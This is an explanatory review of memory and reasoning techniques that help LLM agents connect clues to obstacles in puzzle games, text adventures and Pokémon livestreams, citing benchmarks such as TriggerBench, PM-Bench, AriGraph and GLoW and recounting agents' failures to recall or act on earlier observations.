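Qian and colleagues also tested each part separately at the middle level of difficulty. With GPT-4o, the basic agent needed 9.8 hints, compared with 6.8 when it had only the task list, 7.2 when it had only the tool proposals, and 5.0 when it had both. The list helps partly because it keeps a record of obstacles, which the basic agent forgets after 10 actions. The tool proposals add no such record, so their benefit is better evidence that the basic agent was failing to connect things it could already see.

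In its logs, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in front of a safe with a slot while carrying the card that fitted it, clicked on the safe once and walked away. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and tried a bunch of keys on a licence plate that was held on by four screws. Relative to how often the games required each action, agents needed the most hints for typing in codes and combining tools, which are also the actions with the most possibilities to choose from.

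EscapeAgent makes fewer comparisons than COAST because each round involves a single new tool or task instead of every clue and every past event. However, it doesn't return to old pairs. When the agent picks up the magnet, the harness prompts the model to consider it for the tasks already on the list, including the drain. Later prompts are about newer tools or tasks, so if the model misses the link the first time, the agent has to find it through its ordinary reasoning. COAST has another chance to find a missed link in every mapping phase.

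### Do models remember without being prompted?

Both designs work by prompting the model to look for connections. Without such a prompt, the agent has to rely on prospective memory, so seeing the magnet must be enough to remind it that it meant to get the key.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this connection in conversations. Early on, a user mentions in passing that their cello is in the trunk of a taxi. After the conversation has moved on to other things, the user says that they have arrived, and the assistant should remind them about the cello. To check whether the model can still find the fact, the researchers also take the same conversation and ask directly where the cello is.

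GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave unprompted reminders in over 90% of cases when the input held little besides the fact and the cue, but in under 40% at 100,000 tokens. Forgetting can't explain this drop, since the model could still find the fact in the input when asked.

The benchmark has 1,265 tests. In some, the user adds a distracting request to the message that should trigger the reminder. In others, the user has already dealt with the problem, so the assistant should not mention it. The table gives accuracy in conversations that average about 2,500 tokens.

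| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, with a distraction | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with A-MEM | 51.0% | 23.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 rarely failed to give a needed reminder, but it also gave one in more than half of the cases where the matter was already settled. A puzzle agent with this habit would keep going back to the empty drain. That wastes steps, but in a puzzle it is probably less harmful than never thinking of the drain at all.

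The distraction matters for puzzles because an agent is usually busy with another task when it finds a magnet. If it enters the storeroom to look for a lamp, finding the lamp is the explicit request, and the weaker models in the table would often attend only to that.

Reminders were also much more common when the user mentioned the fact and asked for a warning if they forgot it. In tests about where things are and what state they are in, this request raised GPT-4.1's rate of giving the reminder from 57.4% to 100%, although it didn't reveal what the cue would be. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, the request raised the rate from 31.5% to 80.6%. An agent may be able to use this in its own notes by recording what it still has to do. For example, it could write "Iron key in drain, come back for it when something can lift it" instead of just "there is an iron key in the drain".

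Long reasoning just before the cue, by contrast, seems to make a model less likely to connect the cue to the earlier fact. Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen3 reasoning model solve a competition maths problem between the fact and the cue, and kept its reasoning in the input. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% of the time after those that took around 50,000. Among problems that took 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder somewhat more often after those it had solved (47.1%) than after those it had got wrong (37.8%). An agent that has just struggled with a code lock may therefore be more likely to overlook the magnet.

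### Can a better search find the link?

More memory capacity doesn't seem to be enough for an agent to connect a clue to the problem it solves. *MemUse* (2026) tests whether assistants use old facts naturally in conversation. Changing memory capacity shifted scores on direct questions by about 33 points, but shifted scores for natural use by at most about 8.

A cue can be hard to connect to a stored fact because the two may look nothing alike, a problem *Locomo-Plus* (2026) calls "cue-trigger semantic disconnect". One remedy is to train the search to recognise associations, as *Madeleine* (2026) does with data from simulated lives. In one of its tests, John takes salsa lessons for his cousin's wedding, and a month later he gets everyone dancing at an office party. Training raised the relevant memory from 39th to first in the embedding model's ranking.

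Without extra training, two embedding models did fairly well when the connection was causal, leaving 11% and 13% of causally connected memories out of their top ten results. They missed 33% to 43% of memories connected through a person's goals or values, and training reduced this to between 20% and 24%. Such training might also help a puzzle agent, because an obstacle is a kind of unfinished goal, but the tests used conversations rather than games.

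The model could also guess what the stored fact might be before searching for it. Li and colleagues, whose six memory systems rarely retrieved a nut allergy for a macaron recipe, give the example of a user who asks about using lilies, which are poisonous to cats, as a centrepiece. Searching for "what could make lilies dangerous for this user?" finds nothing because no stored fact resembles the question. The model has to think of cats, and perhaps of birds and toddlers as well, before it can try a search that works, such as "does the user keep a cat?" Li and colleagues consider such guessing too unreliable for safety. It is more promising in a puzzle, where a wrong guess only wastes a search. For example, an agent that finds a magnet could search its memory for iron, steel, keys, nails and anything out of reach.

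### Larger memories produce more false matches

An agent that looks for links on its own also has to decide when a match is good enough to pursue. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, show that this becomes harder as the memory grows. They set a similarity threshold so that an assistant with 8 irrelevant memories would bring one up 5% of the time. With 2,048 memories and the same threshold, it did so 84% to 100% of the time, because having more irrelevant memories makes it more likely that one scores highly by chance.

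If the scores of N irrelevant memories are independent, then keeping the overall false-alarm rate at α requires each memory to raise a false alarm with a probability of only

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

With α at 5%, p is 0.64% for 8 memories, 0.05% for 96, and 0.0025% for 2,048. A threshold that strict will also reject many of the right memories.

A cleverer way of deciding can't escape the problem entirely. Chen and Wang prove that if the relevant memory is equally likely to be any of the N, the chance of bringing it up is at most

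α + √(α(1 − α)χ²/N)

where χ² measures how easily one relevant memory can be told apart from an irrelevant one. To find the right memory 55% of the time with 5% false alarms, χ² has to be at least 5.3 times N. This limit depends on what the record contains, and no later processing of that record can raise χ².

Chen and Wang also tested a way to adjust the threshold automatically. The assistant compares the current message's best match in the store with the best matches for the user's earlier messages, and speaks only if the current one ranks in the top 5%. On one benchmark of long conversations, this kept false alarms between 3% and 6% as the store grew, but it was less reliable on another.

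A puzzle agent can tolerate many more false alarms than an assistant can, because considering the wrong object does little harm. It can also limit how many comparisons it makes. An agent may have thousands of observations but only eight unsolved obstacles, and comparing a clue such as a magnet with those eight is much easier than comparing it with every observation. This is a good reason to keep a separate list of obstacles and delete solved ones.

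### Acting at the right moment

The agent has to recall its intention and also judge whether it is time to act. Liu and Gabriel test this in *PM-Bench*, where an agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, it chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any of its pending tasks is due. Some tasks are due at a set time, such as taking medicine at 21:00. Others depend on an event, such as a free slot appearing in a booking portal. The week has 81 scored tasks and 74 decoys. The agent also has 11 sources of information, including a clock and email, but sees their contents only if it checks them.

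The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of actions taken when due, FP the number taken when not due, and FN the number missed. Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups, five of which appear here. The F1 scores are averages over the models, and the wrong actions are totals.

| Setup | F1 | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.0% | 199 |
| One agent with a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 |
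| One agent that can switch on regular reminders to check its sources | 65.1% | 178 |
| One agent with automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |
| A coordinator with three specialist agents | 45.2% | 273 |

The best single result was 79.1%, from GPT-5.4 with optional reminders. The to-do list cut wrong actions by a third, but its effect on F1 varied by model. It raised F1 by 11 points for Mistral Small and lowered it by 9 for Mistral Large. Frequent automatic reminders led agents to do things that weren't due.

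In *PM-Bench*, agents did worst when they had to check a source other than the clock to find the cue. They caught no more than 16.7% of those tasks in any setup. A puzzle agent has a similar problem when pulling a lever changes a room on the other side of the map, because it won't see the change unless it goes back to that room. *PM-Bench* is easier than a puzzle in one respect, since the agent picks actions from a menu and never has to invent one, such as lowering a magnet into a drain.

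Bei and colleagues' memory system, PRO-MEMORY, separates an intention from the decision to act on it. At each step, the model selects a few pending intentions that the new observation might affect and rereads the earlier observations behind them. It then decides whether to act, wait, or look for missing information. It chooses the specific action only at this point.

On *PM-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.2% without a memory system, 66.2% with an ordinary search over past observations, and 76.0% with PRO-MEMORY. The benefit of the separation is clearer with the smaller Claude Haiku. Ordinary search raised its false-alarm rate from 57.5% to 75.0%, apparently because retrieving an intention prompted the model to act on it. PRO-MEMORY lowered the rate to 7.5%.

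Ordinary code can do some of this work. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) stores each intention as a structured record and uses code to track which ones are still pending, so the language model only has to judge how they apply to the current situation. With this design, small models scored higher on *PM-Bench* than a large model did with the published setup.

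## Does keeping a map or model of the game world help?

Most of the memories described so far record what happened to the agent. An agent can also record the state of the world, such as which room is north of which, where each object is now, and what each lever does. These records greatly raised the scores of models from 2024 in games about finding things and remembering where they are. They are less helpful for connecting a magnet to an iron key, because that connection isn't part of the layout.

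Models don't reliably work out the layout from their history alone. In Liu and colleagues' TextWorld quizzes, GPT-5.1 had its full history in the input but correctly answered only 46% of the questions about directions between rooms and 44% of the questions about which key fits which lock.

### How AriGraph turns text into a graph

*AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2025) stores the game world as a knowledge graph. Each point represents a thing, such as a room or an object, and each labelled line between two points represents a relation.

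At every step, a language model breaks the new observation into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "kitchen, contains, apple". The extended version, *AriGraph* (2024), includes the prompt, which limits each triplet to seven words and calls for concrete facts. The model has to mark guesses as guesses, so it may write that John "could be" the winner but not that he will be.

The harness then gathers the stored triplets about the same things and prompts the model to identify which are out of date. If the agent takes an item from a locker, "item, is in, inventory" replaces "item, is in, locker". The prompt includes several reminders to keep a triplet when in doubt.

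AriGraph also stores the full text of each observation and links it to every triplet the model extracted at that step. If the model left a detail out of the triplets, the agent can still find it in the text through any triplet from that step.

As *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains, memory affects an agent mainly through what the harness puts in the prompt, so AriGraph has to choose which part of its graph to include. It starts with a query and uses embeddings to find the w most similar triplets. The things at both ends of those triplets become new queries, and the search repeats this for d rounds. A query that names a thing in the graph usually returns the triplets containing it, so the search moves from one thing to its neighbours. Because it matches by meaning, the search can also find triplets that aren't linked to the query. For example, a search for "grill" can find "bbq, used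 for, grilling" even if no line connects "grill" and "grilling".

To choose which full observations to return, AriGraph scores each one by

relevance = (n / N) · log N

where N is the number of triplets from that observation and n is how many of them the search found. If the search finds two of an observation's four triplets, the relevance is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it finds two out of 20, the relevance is 0.30. The logarithm is there to keep observations with little information from scoring highly. It also means that an observation with only one triplet always scores zero, which is a drawback in text adventures, where a one-line reply such as "Something glints in the drain" may be the whole clue.

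### The magnet and the key as a graph

In the running example, the graph might contain these triplets by step 240:

| When | Triplets added |
|---|---|
| Step 5 | north door, is in, hall; north door, is, locked |
| Step 20 | drain, is in, yard; key, is in, drain; key, is made of, iron; key, is, out of reach |
| While walking around | yard, is east of, hall; storeroom, is west of, hall |
| Step 240 | shelf, is in, storeroom; magnet, is on, shelf |

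A path leads from the magnet to the key through the shelf, the storeroom, the hall, the yard and the drain. A search that follows the lines therefore needs six rounds to reach the key, and in a large game it would retrieve much of the map along the way. The path also contains no information about what magnets do, so it would connect a broom on the same shelf to the key equally well.

The connection "magnet, attracts, iron" would be useful because it would put the key two links from the magnet. But the model is prompted for facts from the observation, and this one comes from pretrained knowledge. The search might still find "key, is made of, iron" from "magnet" because the words are related in meaning, but an ordinary similarity search would be just as likely to find it.

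A harness could prompt the model to add what it knows about each new object, but this would also add many useless triplets. Otherwise, the model itself has to connect the magnet to the key.

Once the graph contains the relevant locations, it is very useful. It shows that the key is in the drain, the drain is in the yard, and the way there is east through the hall. Ariadne, the agent that Anokhin and colleagues built around AriGraph, has a "go to" command that finds the route in the graph and follows it, so the agent is much less likely to get lost on the way to the drain.

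### What did the graph add in text games?

Anokhin and colleagues tested Ariadne on three kinds of game built with TextWorld:

- **Treasure Hunt:** The player goes from locker to locker. Each one contains a key and a note that directs the player to the next key, and the last contains the treasure. The basic version has 12 rooms.
- **Cleaning:** Eleven items are in the wrong rooms of a nine-room house. The player earns points for returning them and loses points for moving things that were already in place.
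- **Cooking:** The player finds a recipe, collects the ingredients and prepares them. One wrong action ends the game.

The comparison agents had the same planner and the same way of choosing actions, and only their memory differed. All of them used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. The scores are shares of the maximum, averaged over the best three of five runs:

| Memory or player | Treasure Hunt | Cooking | Cleaning |
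|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 18% | 5% |
| Summary | 33% | 52% | 35% |
| Similarity search | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| The *Generative Agents* scoring rule | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| AriGraph | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| AriGraph without full observations | 100% | 64% | 92% |
| AriGraph without the exploration aid | 87% | 87% | 76% |
| People, average | 96% | 32% | 59% |
| People, best three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

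(Another agent, Reflexion, scored 93%, 100% and 27%, but it could learn from its earlier attempts at the same game.)

AriGraph also did well in bigger games. It scored 100% in a hunt with 36 rooms and seven keys, while the summary and the similarity search scored 17% in a smaller hunt with 16 rooms.

Keeping the full observations helped in Cooking, where the agent has to follow the exact wording of a recipe. In Cleaning, the agent did better without them. Its old observations describe rooms as they were before it tidied them, and Anokhin and colleagues think filtering out outdated locations matters more there than keeping everything.

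The exploration aid lists exits that the agent has seen but not yet used. It added 13 points in both Treasure Hunt and Cooking, so AriGraph's success came partly from this list, not only from better recall of facts.

A second test used NetHack, a dungeon game in which an existing agent normally receives a description of everything it has explored on the current level. When that agent could see only the current room, its average score fell from 675 to 342. Ariadne, which also saw only the current room, scored 593. Each setup was run only three times and scores varied widely, but the result suggests that Ariadne's graph made up for much of the missing description.

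These games mostly test whether an agent can store facts and find them again. In Treasure Hunt, written instructions tell the agent where to go next, so it doesn't have to guess what a key is for. Cleaning is closer to the magnet puzzle, because the agent has to know that a toothbrush doesn't belong in the dining room. Of the basic games, AriGraph scored lowest on Cleaning.

The comparison with the full history is probably out of date. In the generated *AgentOdyssey* games, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed an average of 47.7% of the main quest stages with its full history, 30.0% with similarity search plus recent steps, and 24.1% with recent steps alone. The full history did best in all six games. The experiment didn't include a graph, which might have done better still, but a model that can use a long history has less to gain from one.

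Findings from other uses of graphs don't settle whether a map or model of the game world helps. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on graph memories for dialogue as inconsistent.

The saving in tokens is more likely to last. Ariadne's input averaged about 6,000 tokens per step, while the full-history agent's had reached 14,000 by step 150. In *AgentOdyssey*, GPT-5 with its full history used about 51,600 tokens per step in five of the games, and the other agents used 2,500 to 3,400.

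### GLoW: which discoveries are worth returning to?

An agent's model of the game world can also record which places have led to progress and what stopped the agent there. GLoW, introduced in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025), does this for games on Jericho. It keeps an archive of game states and alternates between choosing a state to return to and exploring from it.

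To choose a state to return to, GLoW stores the five playthroughs with the highest peak scores. A language model reads them and picks out important states. For each one, it notes the score the agent reached from there and how many more points might lie beyond it. The second judgement matters for puzzles because a state that has led to few points so far may still be worth revisiting. For example, if several good playthroughs all end at the same troll, something valuable may lie behind it. The model then chooses an archived state that fits this analysis, and the harness returns to it by replaying the stored actions.

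From there, the agent makes three attempts of up to 50 steps each. After each attempt, the model compares it with the others from the same state and with the five best playthroughs. It writes down two to four key situations, which actions helped or hurt in each, and why. Kim and Hwang base this on the idea of an advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected reward from that state in general. GLoW doesn't calculate these numbers. The model estimates the advantages in words by comparing what happened.

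In Kim and Hwang's example from *Zork I*, an agent reaches the cellar without a sword and fails to get past the troll. Taking the sword earns no points, so the agent can't tell from the score that the sword matters. The model can compare several attempts and conclude that the agent needs the sword to get past the troll.

An agent can discover a link this way without recognising it in advance. This would work for the magnet and the key only after the agent had tried the magnet on the drain, though it might also lead the agent back to the drain with different objects until one worked.

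Kim and Hwang ran GLoW with GPT-4.1-mini on ten Jericho games, three times each. Here are the average best scores in six of them, in each game's own points. XTX is a reinforcement learning system that learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives.

| Game | GLoW, 1,000 steps | Best other language-model agent, 1,000 steps | XTX, 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 73.0 | 51.7 | 103.4 |
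| *Ludicorp* | 73.7 | 32.0 | 78.8 |
| *Deephome* | 75.0 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| *Enchanter* | 61.7 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| *Detective* | 310.0 | 316.7 | 312.2 |
| *Pentari* | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |

GLoW was the best language-model agent in seven of the ten games. Kim and Hwang report that it performs about as well as the best reinforcement learning methods with 100 to 800 times fewer interactions with the game.

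Most of that saving probably comes from the language model rather than from GLoW's memory. A plain agent that played 20 separate episodes of 50 steps scored 48.3 in *Zork I*. Three of the reinforcement learning systems scored lower with between 100,000 and 1.6 million steps. Those systems had to learn from the game much of what a language model already knows from training, such as that lamps are useful in the dark.

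The comparison with other language-model agents is better evidence that the memory itself helps. In *Ludicorp*, the score fell from 73.7 to 54.7 without the comparison of attempts, to 63.3 without the stored playthroughs, and to 22.0 without either. The effects were smaller in most other games, and some scores varied too much between runs for small differences to be meaningful.

*Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2026), the later version of the same work, also reports that GLoW with stronger models beat all previous methods in four of the six harder games. Still, 73 points in *Zork I* is about a fifth of the maximum. GPT-6 Astra later played Jericho games with only the full history, and its scores suggest that a strong model can get far without this kind of memory.

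GLoW can also keep returning to the same point, an advantage that a player in a single continuous episode lacks. Like Ariadne, it also receives a list of valid commands at each step. If the agent stood at the drain holding the magnet, that list might include "put magnet in drain", which would give away the answer.

### A crank that turns another room

A map records where things are, but some puzzles depend on cause and effect. One example is the hardest puzzle in Derek James's ten-room dungeon, which Claude Opus 5 finished in August 2026. A crank in one room turns a round room elsewhere. The round room has two openings, and the player can enter it only when one lines up with a doorway in a neighbouring room. A diagram beside the crank shows which passages are open by marking each compass direction green or red.

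James's harness has four kinds of memory:

- **A map**, which the agent updates as it plays.
- **A list of hypotheses.** Before each action, the harness prompts the model to consider which action would tell it the most about them. Afterwards, the model can add, revise, confirm or discard a hypothesis.
- **A causal graph**, in which a line means that one thing causes another.
- **A log** of the agent's actions and the changes in the world.

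An agent can use a list of hypotheses to record ideas that it can't test yet. At step 20 of the running example, it could write "the key in the drain may open the north door" and test the idea once it has the key.

For months, models failed even with the map and the hypotheses. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (James, June 2026) reported this failure in models up to Claude Opus 4.8. The models mistook the diagram for the thing they had to change, or assumed that the crank changed the exits of the room it was in. When they found a change elsewhere, they rarely traced it back to the crank.

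A model can also identify a cause and fail to record it. *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* (James, July) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that a closed doorway had opened and correctly reasoned that the crank controlled the round room. It never added this to the causal graph, although the player has to turn the crank again later. In a single run, Claude Fable 5 added the correct line, with the evidence that the foyer's north arch was open at the crank's third position and had been closed at the first and fourth.

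Fable 5 worked out the round room in two of three trials but didn't finish the dungeon. Opus 5 did, and James, in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes how it got there:

| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The crank turns the foyer | Turn the crank until east is green, then look in the foyer | Nothing has changed, so the model rejects it |
| The crank opens the gold lock | Turn the crank until south is green, then look at the lock | The lock is still closed, so the model rejects it |
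| The crank turns the round room | None planned | On returning to the foyer, the model sees that the north passage is open and updates its causal graph |

The model rejected its first idea too quickly, after testing only one crank position. The idea was wrong, but the foyer was the right place to look, because its north arch opens when the diagram shows south in green. The model had also noted that it could check the arch again on its trip to the gold lock. An agent that records only "the crank does not affect the foyer" would have little reason to check again, so a better record includes the crank position it tested.

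Opus 5 needed 76 turns for the whole dungeon, compared with 48 for a perfect solution. It had the most trouble with a panel that opens when the player focuses light on it through a magnifying glass. The model formed three wrong hypotheses and wasted seven turns there. It also put down the lantern, the light source it needed, and almost left without it.

This evidence comes from one successful run in one author's test. James had also adjusted the harness the night before, and he doesn't report a run of Opus 5 without it. The earlier failures show that the harness wasn't sufficient, but not whether Opus 5 needed it.

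### What can go wrong with a stored model of the world?

The model that writes the graph can make mistakes. When Anokhin and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3 70B, AriGraph's scores fell to 47% in Treasure Hunt, 67% in Cooking and 50% in Cleaning. Llama also did the planning, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from a worse graph. They didn't measure how accurate their graphs were, because two correct graphs of the same world can use different words and connections.

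Entries also go out of date. AriGraph replaces old triplets only when a new observation mentions the same things, so a change in a distant room leaves the graph wrong until the agent sees that room again. Its instruction to keep triplets when in doubt can also preserve false ones. For example, after the agent lifts the key, the model should replace "key, is in, drain", but it might keep "key, is, out of reach" as a separate fact.

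An out-of-date map can do more harm than no map, because it gives the agent a reason not to check its surroundings. If the map still shows the foyer's north passage as closed after it has opened, an agent that trusts the map will plan routes around the passage.

The designer's choice of structure can also cause trouble. AriGraph's exploration aid relies on rules, written by its designers, about which triplets describe rooms and exits. *Letting Claude Play Text Adventures* proposes having the harness build a map automatically from the game's text, but warns that mazes and moving rooms such as elevators would cause problems. James's round room would too, because "foyer, north, round room" is true only at some positions of the crank. The map needs a condition on that connection, and a simple triplet has no natural place for one.

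The programmer can instead give Claude a tool for linking rooms itself. This lets the model decide what counts as a connection, but it has to remember to use the tool, and Sonnet 4.6 failed to do so with the causal graph. A model can even choose its own format, as GPT-6 Astra did when it devised a notation for its notes.

*Schema* (2026) proposes a more flexible structure, in which the agent writes its model of the world as computer programs. A program can express a condition such as "the passage is open if the crank is in position three", and the agent can test the program by checking whether it predicts the recorded history. A program in which the crank opens the gold lock would fail this test as soon as the agent had turned the crank and found the lock still closed. The test covers only what the agent has already observed, so the agent still has to walk back to the foyer to find out whether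 the passage has opened.

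## Why do agents chase the wrong goal or get stuck?

An agent with a mistake in its notes may have no reason to check it, so the mistake can last a long time. On Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream on which Anthropic's Claude models have played *Pokémon Red* since early 2025, one model searched a single building for weeks, partly because it had decided that items on the floor, which included the key it needed, were worthless.

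*Pokémon Red* is a children's role-playing game about catching creatures and battling with them. The player has to win eight badges and then beat a final series of opponents. The route has many typical adventure-game obstacles, such as doors that need a card key, a road that opens only after the player talks to someone, and boulders to push onto switches.

Below, a "belief" is a claim that the model writes in its reasoning or notes and then acts on.

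### What could Claude remember?

*Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog post, describes the harness used in the first version of the stream. At every turn, the harness sent Claude 3.7 Sonnet its instructions, its notes and the recent history. Claude could press buttons, edit its notes, or walk to a spot on the screen by giving the coordinates to a navigation tool. When the history passed a set number of turns, the harness compacted it but kept the notes, which had sections for the current situation, progress, objectives and inventory. After each compaction, a second model reviewed the notes and pointed out contradictions and gaps.

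The harness also read facts from the game's memory and showed them with each screenshot, including the player's location, badges and items, and which tiles the player could walk on. So Claude never had to remember what it was carrying, but it did have to remember which doors it had failed to open, where it had already looked, and what it was trying to do.

The table shows how far each model got. A step is one round of reasoning followed by an action.

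| Model | Furthest point | One place where it got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Third badge | Mt. Moon, an early cave: 78 hours in one run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (from late 2025) | Victory Road, the last cave | A mansion with switches: 112,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Victory Road, after about 30,000 steps | Victory Road: months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (finished May 2026) | The end of the game | One boulder puzzle: nearly a day |

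Most of what follows about the three Opus models comes from *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 account by a regular viewer, and from other viewers' comments on it.

### The key on the floor

Silph Co. is an office building with many floors. The player needs the Card Key to get through it, and the key lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way corner. This puzzle is much easier than the magnet and the drain, because a locked door already suggests a key.

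Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 in the whole game before that. It treated items on the ground as worthless and usually failed to notice them, although the harness marked people and items with small text labels that told them apart. On the rare occasions when it saw the Card Key, it often mistook it for an unimportant character and walked on. It rechecked the floors for weeks before picking up the key for no obvious reason.

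Believing that a key is worthless can stop an agent from linking it to the door in two ways. The agent has no reason to write down where the key is, so it can't retrieve the location later. And when it comes across the key again, it has already ruled it out as the answer.

Claude had two problems besides this belief. It often didn't see the item at all, and it couldn't keep track of the building's many floors in its notes. The record doesn't show how many of the 50,000 steps each problem wasted. A good test would have been to add a line to the notes, such as "the Card Key may be lying on the floor". If Claude had then found the key quickly, that would have shown the belief was the main problem.

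A viewer commenting on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) described an even stranger belief held by Claude 3.7. Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but the Mt. Moon cave splits it into two halves with the same name. Claude concluded that it could reach the city from the near half without going through the cave. Whenever it wandered into the cave, it let its Pokémon faint on purpose, even if it was well on its way to the exit. The game then put it back outside the entrance, where it could keep looking for a path that didn't exist.

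The viewer thought there was basically no chance that Claude would question this belief. Claude reached Cerulean City after about 69 hours around Mt. Moon, when a second model in the harness flagged that it was in a loop. The second model may have detected the loop because it hadn't spent the previous hours reasoning from the same false premise.

*On Getting Unstuck* (2026) attributes many of these episodes to Claude writing down wild guesses and then treating them as facts. This explanation fits the incidents, but it came partly from Opus 4.7, which the writer had asked for its favourite moments of being stuck.

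### How long can a false note last?

Agents quickly catch some of their false notes. Claude 3.7 once noted that it was outside a Pokémon Center, where the player heals the team, when it was outside an ordinary house. It tried to go in, nothing happened, and it realized its mistake within a few steps.

A note that rules out an action lasts much longer. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) used a different, very simple harness, at first with a small local model. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then trusted the note over the screen for its remaining 1,800-odd turns, until the run was abandoned. One successful step would have disproved the note, but an agent that trusts it has no reason to try.

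The writer then added a rule to the prompt, telling the model that the notes are its own past guesses and that it should treat any claim that it is stuck as a hypothesis, which it should test by reading the screen again and taking one concrete action. The rule seems sensible, but the writer didn't report comparing the same model with and without it.

Stronger models make similar mistakes. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of *Pokémon Yellow Legacy* in which Google's Gemini was stuck in a loop for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. The agent wanted to fly to a power plant but kept overshooting its choice in a menu, so it wrote a tool to work the menu. It deleted the old tool to make room and wrote in its permanent notes that it must use the new one and trust its output. But it called the new tool in the wrong format, so the harness never ran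 it as intended.

Notes can also have too little effect. Claude 3.7 wrote in its notes that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through an eastern wall, yet it tried the wall again every time it saw it. According to the same viewer, it also tended to go wherever its notes mentioned most often. It once reached a ladder it had rarely got to, then ran back to check one it had seen hundreds of times.

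Favoring places with many notes is a bad way to explore, because those are the places the agent knows best. Phan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text adventures, where models with long histories became more likely to repeat old actions. Even a warning to avoid a place can remind the agent of it. A list of untried exits, like the one in AriGraph, avoids this problem because it contains only new places.

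### Deleting a note that is still needed

After the stream's second run, the harness gained separate files for short-term and long-term memory, which Claude could edit and archive. In the third run, Claude 3.7 lost a battle near Mt. Moon and woke up at a Pokémon Center it had visited before. It wrongly concluded that it had already got through the cave and deleted all its notes about the route.

Claude lost useful notes because it misjudged its progress. The tools for editing the notes worked as intended, and a larger or better-organised store wouldn't have prevented the loss unless it also kept deleted text.

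Opus 4.6 lost something smaller that may have mattered more. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and Claude had great trouble identifying the switches. One commenter recalls that it once made a note of what a switch looked like. The note helped with the switch puzzles that followed, until Claude deleted it in an overzealous clean-up of its memory. (The commenter was writing from memory and marked this as a recollection.)

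A description of a floor tile probably seems useless to the agent once it has solved the current puzzle. Whether the description is still useful depends on whether more such tiles appear later, which the agent can't know when it deletes notes. Compaction has the same problem. A harness could reduce the damage by archiving notes instead of deleting them, as Mem0 did in effect when it stopped deleting memories, but the agent would still need a reason to look in the archive.

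### Seeing only what it is looking for

Team Rocket's Hideout is a maze in which arrows on the floor push the player along. At one spot, Claude Opus 4.5 could make progress only by crossing two arrows just to the left of its character, but the elevator it was looking for was to the right. It came to this spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. It spent around 9,000 steps on the problem.

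Claude's expectations seem to have contributed to these mistakes, along with its poor eyesight. It mixed up the arrows with some green boxes and tried to step onto the boxes, but mostly when it was close to its goal. Elsewhere it could usually tell the two apart. It also saw elevators that weren't there, and once announced that it had found the elevator when it was looking at a pair of tables. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that, more generally, the nearer Opus 4.5 thought it was to its goal, the more it tended to see what it expected to see.

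In the table of six steps for the key in the drain, recording comes first and choosing a goal comes fifth, but the hideout shows that an agent's current goal also affects what it notices, and so what it can record. An agent that is sure the lamp is to the right may walk past the drain on the left without recording it.

The same can happen with text. Karten and colleagues report that one of their Gemini agents spent days on a switch puzzle in *Pokémon Crystal* because it had skipped the dialogue containing the hint after winning a battle. No memory system could have retrieved the hint, because the agent never read it properly.

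### Leaving something behind, and leaving too soon

Pushing the boulders in Victory Road also requires an item from several areas earlier. The player needs a move called Strength, which a character gives in exchange for a set of gold teeth lying on the ground in a park called the Safari Zone. Opus 4.5 searched the park systematically and took another item it needed, but it left the teeth behind, even though it had mentioned them before and knew about the trade.

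Claude went back for the teeth only after spending 112,000 steps in the mansion. The gap between seeing them and picking them up was therefore more than 100,000 steps, several hundred times the average of 251 that *FlashAdventure* measured for people. Once Claude realised what it needed, it followed its notes back quickly.

Claude's memory evidently worked across this gap, so its mistake was in what it chose to do on the first visit. It isn't clear from the log why it chose badly. Perhaps it was thinking only about the other item, or perhaps it was again acting on its belief that things on the ground were worthless.

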